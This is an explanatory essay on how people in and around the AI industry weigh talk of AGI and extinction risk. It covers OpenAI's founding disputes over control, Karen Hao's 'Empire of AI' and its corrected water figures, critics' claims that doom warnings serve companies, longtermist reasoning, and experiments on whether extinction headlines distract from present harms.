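By mid-2017 the founders had realised how much computing power they would need. In an email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever told Musk that less than $10 billion in hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. The founders began to design a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority stake and "initial control". He expected his share of the votes to fall to about a quarter as the board grew, perhaps to 16 people if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

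On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been afraid to raise their concerns. They said Musk's proposal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", a phrase that ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes. Musk had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it mattered a great deal to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it would be foolish to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

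They also didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked him whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". They admitted that the prospect of a financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

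Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that Musk had once suggested he might pass "it" on to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was the defendant, so his account of Musk calls for some caution. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

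The September email may count against Hao's argument. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing their biggest donor because they feared what one man might do with AGI. If AGI had been only a sales pitch, they would have had no reason to write that to the two people who already knew the pitch. The dispute also involved plenty of ambition over titles, shares and board seats.

Hao argues that belief and ambition grow together among people in the AI industry. She told Drilled that she had expected a wider gap between what they said in public and what they believed, but found that the gap "collapses over time" and that their beliefs "become molded by what they need to accumulate more power and wealth". Some employees told her early on that they didn't really believe in AGI but liked the salary and the research budget, and later became complete believers. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI’s Secrets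 are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that it was really hard to work out whether Altman holds these beliefs or merely finds them useful.

This explanation works well for employees who changed their minds after joining, but less well for the founders, who worried about Google before they had a company that could benefit from the worry. It can also explain almost any case, since a cynical founder can be said to want power and a sincere one to have deceived himself into wanting it.

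The remedies the founders considered give Hao a better defence. The people who most feared a dictatorship wanted a broader board and a time limit on Musk's control. Apart from Brockman's undated government project, they didn't propose giving anyone outside their circle authority over AGI. Their sincerity is a good answer to a charge of fraud, but Hao's main charge is that a few people decided they should be in control, which is true.

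In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He wrote that OpenAI should keep it by trying its best to remain a non-profit and putting more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He seems to have been serious about both the strategy and the danger.

### The 2023 firing

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after what de Haro describes as a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Hao told Democracy Now! that clashes between boomers and doomers ultimately led to these events. Sutskever, who was on the board, took the danger of AI seriously. According to The Nation (2025), Hao describes two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence.

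But Hao's book also gives a more ordinary explanation for Altman's firing, one that doesn't depend on beliefs about AI. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the board fired Altman because employees had complained and because he had repeatedly lied to board members. Hao writes that he had habitually manipulated and lied to people for years, and her account largely matches Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*.

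Altman's firing is therefore weak evidence of a conflict over beliefs, but his return is stronger evidence of who held power at OpenAI. The founders had set up a non-profit board so that people without a financial stake could overrule the company's leader. The board did so once, but couldn't uphold its decision against opposition from staff and investors.

### Hao's evidence and the water error

Hao interviewed more than 260 people, according to Prometheus Root's *Empire of AI*. The Nation reports that they included more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives, and that she also drew on internal memos and Slack messages. She also reported from Kenya, Colombia and Chile. She spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, but the company disliked the profile she published and refused to speak to her for three years. She told Big Think that OpenAI hasn't responded to the book, although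 Altman recommended two other books about him just before hers came out.

Hao has a lot of evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treated colleagues, much of it corroborated by Hagey's book, but less about what the staff believed. Interviews can show that some employees spoke of AGI with wonder and others with fear, but not how common either attitude was or whether other AI companies resemble OpenAI.

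The book's most serious known mistake was about water. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. In late 2025 Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* that her figure for the residents came to about 0.2 litres per person per day, around a tenth of what people need to drink to stay alive.

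Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that gave Cerrillos's water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Google's filing allowed for 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao had divided that by 5.1 million litres and got 1,045. The residents used 5.1 billion litres in 2019, so the correct ratio is 1.045. In the corrected sentence, the data centre could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos.

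Masley thinks even this is too high, because 169 litres a second is the most Google could have drawn. A Google data centre in Oregon with a similar permit used only about a fifth of its allowance, so he estimates that the Chilean data centre would have added about 3% to demand on the local water system, which serves some 650,000 people. Hao kept the maximum and wrote that the data centre "could use" that much. She argued that any discount would be a guess and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more water for three existing data centres. At the permitted maximum, the Chilean data centre would have taken the equivalent of about 10% of the local system's annual supply, and a town could reasonably worry about that during a drought.

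Hao also corrected a global estimate. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but in the study she cited, that was the estimate for water withdrawn, most of which power plants return to its source. The estimate for water consumed, meaning lost to evaporation, was about a tenth as large.

Hao accepted responsibility for not checking whether the Chilean figures made sense, and Masley praised how directly she dealt with the mistake. Her environmental case loses its most dramatic number, but her account of OpenAI's founders doesn't depend on it.

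### Does "empire" explain anything?

In a passage that Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes* reproduces, Hao writes that she has found "only one metaphor" that captures what these companies are, which is empire. De Haro says she means it as a structural comparison. Prometheus Root objects that the book loses much of its force if a reader doesn't accept the comparison. Masley argues that a country is engaging in trade if it lets in a data centre to gain a taxable industry and nobody loses access to water, and that placing this after descriptions of colonial torture misleads the reader.

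Hao's best defense of the empire analogy concerns consent. She told Democracy Now! that Meta entered New Mexico through a shell company called Greater Kudu LLC, and that residents learned who was behind it only after the deal had closed. People can't bargain properly with a buyer whose name they don't know. But "secretive" describes this well enough, so "imperial" isn't needed. Colonial empires also ruled by force, whereas activists in Cerrillos delayed Google's project for more than five years. Hao sees such resistance as a reason to use the analogy, because empires seem inevitable but have always fallen. It could equally be a reason to drop the analogy, since few colonies were able to refuse what their rulers wanted.

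The labour cases raise a different problem, because at least one of them can be explained without any belief in AGI. Hao met a Venezuelan refugee in Colombia who labelled data through an online platform and sometimes waited four weeks for a task worth a few dollars. After missing one while out for a walk, the refugee stopped going for walks on weekdays. This was before the chatbot boom, when demand came largely from makers of self-driving cars, and low pay and workers' weak bargaining power are enough to explain her situation. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Hao for Masters of Scale, said her own AI company had hired its data labellers in Cairo as full-time employees with health benefits. Hao agreed that this was possible and said most companies choose not to do it.

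Hao's comparison is least useful for explaining the most moving parts of her reporting, which cover how AI companies take resources and treat workers. Mining and clothing companies have also taken resources cheaply and treated workers badly, mostly for profit. Unlike the profit motive, the creed explains why OpenAI's founders thought a handful of people should decide what happens to a technology they expected to change everyone's life.

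### Smaller systems for particular tasks

Hao objects to the pursuit of scale regardless of the consequences, but she doesn't want to abolish AI. She prefers small systems built for particular tasks, like the well-scoped systems Gebru and Torres recommend.

Her main example is again Te Hiku Media, which wanted to transcribe old recordings of Māori speakers for people learning the language. It first asked the community whether they wanted a transcription tool. When they said yes, it explained how it would use and protect the data, and volunteers gave a couple of hundred hours of speech within days. That was enough to train a working speech recogniser.

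Small, carefully chosen datasets also spare workers like Okinyi from reading the worst material. An executive at Appen, a company that supplies data labellers, told Hao that the industry used to clean the data that went into a model, but now puts everything in and controls what comes out. Workers then have to read the worst of that data to build the filters. To support the alternative, Hao wants governments to pay for independent research and people to bargain over the data, land and water that AI companies need.

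Hao's examples show that small systems can be very useful, but not that they could replace general ones. A Māori speech recogniser can't write a computer program, and many ChatGPT users want one product that does many things. Hao also cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose developers said they had trained it for about $6 million. That is evidence that AI can be much cheaper, but DeepSeek is also a general-purpose model.

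Hao's favourite specialised system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize, and needed relatively few chips. It came from DeepMind, whose founders had set out to create AGI.

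## How could a story about the future give companies more power?

A company that believes it should control a powerful technology still needs someone to pay for the work and governments to allow it. So the critics are right only if the story of utopia or doomsday changes what investors, officials or the public do.

The September 2024 version of *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) gives an early list of what technology companies gain from talk of existential risk. Such talk makes their products sound powerful, which is good publicity and encourages investment, and makes their jobs sound important, which helps them recruit. It puts executives at the centre of discussions about regulation. It can lead to burdensome rules that hold back competitors but leave alone the less advanced systems that companies already sell. It also takes up time that regulators might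 spend on copyright or surveillance. News organisations gain too, from the drama and because people tend to think pessimists are intelligent and optimists naive.

These are possible benefits, supported largely by journalism and opinion pieces. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't check every entry. But they report a careful version of the critics' claim, that talk of existential risk benefits companies "regardless of the validity of that concern", while many other versions claim much more.

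### Four separate claims

A critic who says this story gives companies power may mean that it is false, that companies tell it insincerely, that it benefits them, or that it concentrates control of AI. O'Sullivan makes all four claims in his December 2025 essay for Noema. He writes that the story has very little to do with scientific consensus, that it does "very intentional political work", that it justifies "astronomical valuations", and that it helps a small corporate elite keep decisions to itself.

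None of these claims follows from any of the others. Suppose an AI company finds that models like its own can help criminals break into hospital computers. It warns the public, and hospitals buy its security software. The company has profited from a true and sincere warning. If its competitors sell just as much security software, control of the industry is no more concentrated than before.

Small changes to the example show that the remaining claims are separate. The managers might have been sincere but wrong, or they might have issued the warning cynically and turned out to be right. Either way, hospitals might have responded by banning AI, which would have cost the company money. Or a frightened government might have taken over the whole industry, which would have concentrated control without benefiting any company.

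The claims also need different evidence. Only research on AI can establish whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares write on their book's website, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn't affect whether the danger is real." Private emails and decisions that involve sacrifice are evidence about whether AI leaders are sincere, and sales and laws are evidence about whether companies benefit.

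Concentration is the hardest of the four to show, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened if nobody had told the story. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, points out that a few firms already controlled the data and computing power that large models need. Those firms might have dominated AI even without talk of a godlike machine.

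### A promise large enough to attract capital

AI Now makes the argument about money in a chapter of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", meaning a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people weren't set up to coordinate a solution to climate change anyway. By that reasoning, society should build more data centres, because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. AI Now observes that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fix would work, while promoters of AGI can leave AGI to work that out.

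A vast payoff also makes up for a low chance of success. On paper, a 1% chance of owning something worth $100 trillion is worth $1 trillion, so even a sceptical investor may want a share. Longtermists make much the same calculation about future lives.

Investors usually lose interest when a much-promoted product disappoints them, but *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers an explanation of why AGI might be different. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to mean long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation that leaves so much uncertain that the promises are nearly impossible to check in the present. He read statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI and identified nine areas of uncertainty. Four are what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five are its consequences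 for governance, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

Promoters can use each kind of uncertainty. The vagueness Hao described lets them present almost any new model as a step towards AGI and revise the promise after a failure. Makers of a product with one narrow job, such as insulin, find it harder to recover from failure. Uncertainty about timing lets promoters describe AGI as close enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. O'Sullivan makes the same criticism of forecasts that put AGI five to 20 years away. Uncertainty about the consequences can create a market for remedies. Altman is also behind Worldcoin, which presents itself as an identity and financial network for the age of AI, so he offers both a source of disruption and a remedy for it.

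Some of the promises do have dates. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. According to Hendrix's *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2025), SoftBank head Masayoshi Son told President Trump in January 2025 to expect AGI within his term. Both dates are now close, and people could check the forecasts if they agreed on what counts as AGI. So the lack of an agreed definition protects promoters more than the lack of a deadline does. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible. Researchers disputed that view when the paper came out, and progress since then has made it harder to defend.

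Promoters' statements show what investors heard but not why they invested. A better test would compare companies that promise AGI with companies that sell similar products but don't promise it. If the companies that promise AGI raise much more money per dollar of sales, the promise is probably attracting capital. If investment follows sales, the promise probably has little effect.

Some critics think fear attracts money, just as hope does. The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) applies the idea to office software, joking that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle a few work emails. He accepts that the danger may be real and argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". But when he studied more than seventy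 AI commercials, he found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies don't seem to think fear sells software to customers, though it may still impress investors.

The LessWrong forum post *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their...* argues that if warnings of doom were good marketing, all the leading companies would issue them, and the warnings would peak when companies were raising money. According to the post, Meta doesn't issue them, and Amodei published his very optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, when Anthropic was raising a lot of money. The essay's timing is evidence against the idea that Anthropic uses fear to raise money, but it is what one would expect if the company uses optimism to do so.

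### Danger as a reason to trust the builder

In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), Richard Seymour asks why people keep building something they think might kill everyone. He doesn't doubt their good faith. One of his examples is Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic though he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Seymour answers that "the risk is the justification", because conscientious people believe they must build AI before worse people do. O'Sullivan calls such people humanity's "reluctant guardians" and says their role happens to require "massive capital investment, minimal regulation and concentrated decision-making authority".

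In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for this attitude in *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which came out within weeks of each other. Each writer says he is not a prophet but goes on to prophesy. Each also makes his company central to the future without presenting it as a business, which Barkett calls "implicit indispensability". A close reading can show that the two essays share a style, but not that they led any reader to trust either company.

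A warning that AI is dangerous helps the company giving it only if the audience also believes that somebody will build the AI, that this company is more careful than its rivals, and that no public body could do the job instead. The companies undermine one another's claims to be more careful. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter published by the AI training company DeepLearning.AI, the imagined sales pitch is "Unlike the dangerous AI products of my competitors, mine will be safe!" If every company said this, the public would hear several warnings about each company and only that company's own endorsement.

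Governments could turn trust in a few companies into control by keeping other developers out of the market. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes how warnings of catastrophe can support strict licences, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures. These may favour established companies over small ones and open-source developers, "depending on how such measures are designed". The critics' case would be strong if officials cited the danger when giving a few companies permissions or contracts that others couldn't get. It would be weaker if officials cited the same danger when restricting those companies, or gave independent inspectors the power to stop them.

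O'Sullivan's main example of this mechanism is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, but it fits badly. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside talk of superintelligence when it clashes with "the interests of capital and control". If so, pressure from staff and investors was enough to bring Altman back, whether or not anyone believed in a guardian.

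### Future risks and present harms

In a BBC article quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender says companies are distracting people, telling them to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and exploited workers. O'Sullivan's example of what people overlook is an Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device sets routes and monitors bathroom breaks. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems.

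Talk of extinction could distract the public and the press, whose attention is limited, from working conditions in warehouses. It could also lead lawmakers to write rules for future systems and neglect systems already in use. O'Sullivan accuses governments of this neglect and cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its strictest duties on the developers of the largest models. But he acknowledges that the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination. Its duties also fell on the companies that supposedly benefit from "minimal regulation". Trump had revoked the order almost a year before the essay appeared.

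To show that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems like warehouse surveillance, critics would have to find officials who would have acted on those problems without the warnings. If attention to both rises together, or the same bills cover both, the warnings may even help get the present problems addressed.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI with other industries. Companies accused of causing harm usually say that the evidence is weak and that more research is needed, as experts from Meta and YouTube did in a court case about addictive design. AI executives instead claim that their tools could one day wipe out civilisation, something even the nuclear industry never did. AlgorithmWatch sees this as a new strategy for shifting attention away from current harm. But the comparison could equally suggest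 that the executives mean what they say, because if such warnings were so good for business, earlier industries would probably have used them too.

Altman doesn't use the strategy consistently either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They say that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he left out this threat and listed concerns such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation. An executive who wanted to distract lawmakers from present harms would have talked about the threat to humanity and left out those concerns.

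### Inevitability and the race with China

People have little reason to resist a technology if they think it is coming anyway. According to AI Now, talk of AGI implies that if one company doesn't build it, another will, and this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of current systems. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say progress can't be stopped, they mean "you can't stop us". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks the leading AI companies to stop pretending to be "the reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". He wants them to explain the benefits of their products and justify the costs, as ordinary makers of consumer products do.

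Competition with China gives the American government a more specific reason not to interfere. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher whose earlier work focused on China, said that policymakers connect technology so closely with American dominance that they take criticism of technology as a threat to the country's position (Hendrix, 2024, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). She said companies play to that fear, and officials become more willing to listen to them about regulation than to other experts.

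The argument for a race is sound if China would carry on regardless and no agreement with it is possible, because an American pause might then give up a lead without preventing the danger. Anthropic recently set out similar conditions in a statement that Bode quotes in *Selling You The End Of The World*. The company thought slowing down would probably be good, but feared that "the least cautious actors" would catch up without global coordination. The same premises are a reason to seek an agreement, so one test of a company that talks about a race is whether it lobbies for an agreement. Bode dismisses Anthropic's statement as fantasy, but also doubts that the United States could manage a coordinated pause, and so concedes much of what the companies say about inevitability.

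Fear of a foreign rival has attracted public money to AI before. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now reports that the initiative spent a billion dollars and failed even by its own standards. The example shows that a government can fund a race and get very little, but it is not evidence of how close China is now.

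O'Sullivan thinks the claim that AGI is inevitable can make itself come true. Money and researchers go to AGI instead of other approaches to AI, and eventually AGI is the only future anyone has prepared for. This is a good argument against inevitability because it shows that the outcome depends on many choices. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is a fiction, since money can't build an impossible machine. If people build AGI because they believe in it, the forecast that it would arrive was true, even though they could have chosen otherwise.

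This mechanism would be easiest to show in cases where people wanted to refuse something but gave up because they thought somebody else would go ahead. The activists in Cerrillos who delayed Google's data centre are a counterexample, at least locally.

### Who counts as an expert

Finally, critics say the story affects who gets to take part in decisions. AI Now argues that if AGI is going to solve society's hardest problems, people who understand AI start to look like experts on all of them. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms, then have these changes decided for them. O'Sullivan thinks the word "alignment" encourages this because it implies that the main problem is technical rather than political.

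Making AGI the goal can shut people out. Margaret Mitchell, who used to work on technology that assists people with particular tasks, told Hendrix that talk of AGI creates an "illusion of consensus". Everyone seems to agree on a goal that nobody has described, and developers stop asking what a particular group of users needs.

Funding can have a similar effect. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at Data & Society, told Hendrix in 2024 that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and wondered how many other views this crowded out. These funders aren't AI companies, though, and some of the people they support want stricter rules for those companies, so technical insiders can gain influence without the companies gaining any.

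AI Now's most concrete example is a paper in Nature announcing that an automated laboratory using AI had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticised the paper for failing to catch systematic errors. The case shows why specialists matter, but it is a poor example of AGI displacing them, because the laboratory had one well-defined job, as Gebru and Hao recommend, and the chemists' objections reached the public quickly.

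O'Sullivan argues that citizens can decide whether the police should use software that predicts crime without understanding how engineers train an AI system, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. He is right about that kind of question, but finding out whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon takes technical tests. Displacement happens when the people who can run those tests also decide what society should want.

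Comparing who testified to legislatures and sat on advisory bodies before and after AGI became prominent could show whether workers and patients lost influence. AI Now itself calls the struggle over expertise "a familiar fight over the past decade", so they may have had little influence to begin with.

### Does every statement serve the companies?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists the motives that different critics attribute to companies that warn of extinction: advertising their products' power, distracting people from present harms, and seeking rules that shut out competitors. Each motive is plausible, but together they can explain almost anything a company might say, which is a problem for the critics.

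A selfish motive can be found for anything a company says about AI, so finding one gives no reason to distrust any particular statement. A company that calls AI dangerous could be advertising its power or asking for protection from rivals. One that calls AI safe could be trying to avoid regulation, and one that asks for more research could be stalling. If a company took Newport's advice and described AI as an ordinary consumer product, it could be trying to escape special scrutiny. Even criticism of doomsday talk can serve a company. *The Psychology of AI Doom* says that some developers want heavy rules for their competitors, including those who release open models. Those competitors would naturally like people to worry less.

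Critics can partly avoid this by making specific claims, such as that a particular company cited a danger and asked for a licence its smaller rivals couldn't afford. People can check that much more easily than a general claim that warnings serve corporate interests.

Their best answer is an argument that doesn't depend on whether the story is true or sincere. In the summary of its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute says its objection to the industry's course holds "whether or not the technology even works well". It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. O'Sullivan similarly says the real political question is who decides what kinds of intelligence people build. On this view, companies can benefit from almost any statement about AI because they have so much money, computing power and access to officials. A critic can accept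 that Amodei is sincere and that Yudkowsky is right about the danger, and still object that the public can't overrule the people in charge.

But this answer makes the story less important, because if the companies would have had the same power whatever they said, they didn't get it by talking about a machine god. AI Now still needs the story to explain why society would accept such a bargain, and suggests that excitement about what AI might do hides what it has done so far. If the story does persuade people this way, those who expect a godlike machine should be more willing than others to leave companies in charge of it. Serazio describes AI as deeply unpopular, so if the story has persuaded anyone to accept the bargain, it has probably persuaded investors and officials more than the public.

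## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now through discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance, military use and pollution. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an early version of this charge, a 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics made the charge again in September 2026 when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

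In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that, whether or not the executives believe their warnings, the warnings are "a highly convenient way" to avoid the subject of the damage AI is already known to do. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

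The timing is weak evidence that executives planned the alarm as a distraction. Coxon's resignation set it off and they joined in a few days later, so they didn't choose the moment. Lennard also mentions that AI shares fell during the alarm, which cost shareholders money. But her main point doesn't require a plan, since a warning can distract people even if nobody means it to.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, puts more of the blame on longtermist reasoning. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to calculations that let extinction override every other concern. They think these calculations suit AI companies because the companies keep their profits if AI stays controllable, and nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. This argument overlooks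 that many people who warn of extinction ask for a pause in development, which would cost the companies money straight away.

### How a tiny chance can outweigh everything else

Suppose a donor has $1 million, and malaria nets save one life for every $5,000. The donor can save 200 people by buying nets. Now suppose the same money could fund research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, and that ten trillion more people will live if humanity survives. Ten trillion divided by a billion is 10,000, so the research saves 10,000 lives in expectation, fifty times as many as the nets.

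Nobody could measure a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of extinction, but a larger future population can make up for a smaller change. Torres cited an estimate of 10^58 possible future people. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10^48 would be worth ten billion lives. Helping people who are alive today would count for less, because there are only about eight billion of them.

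Longtermists disagree about whether to accept this result. Bostrom came close to accepting it in a 2013 paper, which used a reduction in risk of one in 10^20 to argue that reducing existential risk should dominate when we act from an impersonal concern for humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend "strong longtermism", the view that the best options in today's most important decisions are those that are best for the far future. AlgorithmWatch cites their 2021 paper as its example of the reasoning, but the paper discusses the dependence on tiny probabilities as a serious objection to its argument. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues only that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and says that this doesn't justify violating people's rights. Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for cases in which a minuscule chance of a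 vast payoff determines a decision. He doesn't count AI risk among them, because he thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone is far too high.

The odds that alarmed the public in September were not tiny either. If the chance of extinction is 10% and a policy would cut it to 9%, the policy saves an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. That figure excludes future generations, so rejecting longtermism doesn't change it.

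AlgorithmWatch would have to dispute the 10%, and Loi and colleagues do question such figures. They say that expected-value reasoning ideally uses frequencies from repeated trials, like coin flips, whereas estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements about something that has never happened. They are right that a survey of AI researchers doesn't measure the danger. But decision theorists have worked with subjective probabilities since at least the 1950s, and governments can't calculate the odds of nuclear war from past frequencies either. The lack of a frequency is a reason to distrust any precise estimate, including a very low one.

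Loi and colleagues' better objection is that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate against a later threat to civilisation. They think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, yet it gets much less attention from longtermists. They admit that showing how common the bias is would take empirical research. Some people who worry about extinction had already made a similar argument. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even if no one builds AGI. A longtermist who accepted this would have a reason to work on present harms.

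### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

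One group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

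The table gives the average change in points among people who read about extinction.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

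Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of these changes remained significant: the two increases for existential harm and the February increase for immediate harm. The headlines made people a little more worried about extinction and, if anything, more worried about present harms.

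The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, the largest change in the table. It is in the direction the critics predict, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to see whether their earlier findings would recur, but this one did not recur. The June figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

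But participants could give every danger the highest rating, while editors have limited space on the front page and senators have limited time for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi also included a ranking of risks and a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. They also tested the effect of only five headlines, and months of alarming news might have a larger effect.

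Some people who warn of extinction have overstated the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, says that Hoes checked the common claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

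Later research has examined the related question of what moves people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They concluded that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Their explanations include people's reluctance to think about death and the difficulty of picturing exponential growth. If these conclusions are right, warnings of extinction were too weak in 2025 to draw many people's attention away from present harms. The September panic may have changed that, and nobody has published a repeat of the Zurich experiments since.

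### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. An editor who drops an article about warehouse surveillance to make room for one about extinction also draws attention away from present harms, and an experiment can't detect this if the researchers choose the headlines.

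*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim about institutions into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. A critic who makes this argument has to show that the hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that attention to present harms fell as a result. As a simpler explanation for the increase, the paper suggests that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the fear.

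The most useful study of press coverage would count articles about extinction and about present harms over several years, and check whether coverage of one falls when coverage of the other rises. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often follows existential themes, but that doesn't show which stories those headlines replaced.

The events of 2026 offer rough evidence on this question. In March, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) described how the public had lost interest in the risk of extinction since 2023. Opposition to data centres grew during this lull, and by July it had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026).

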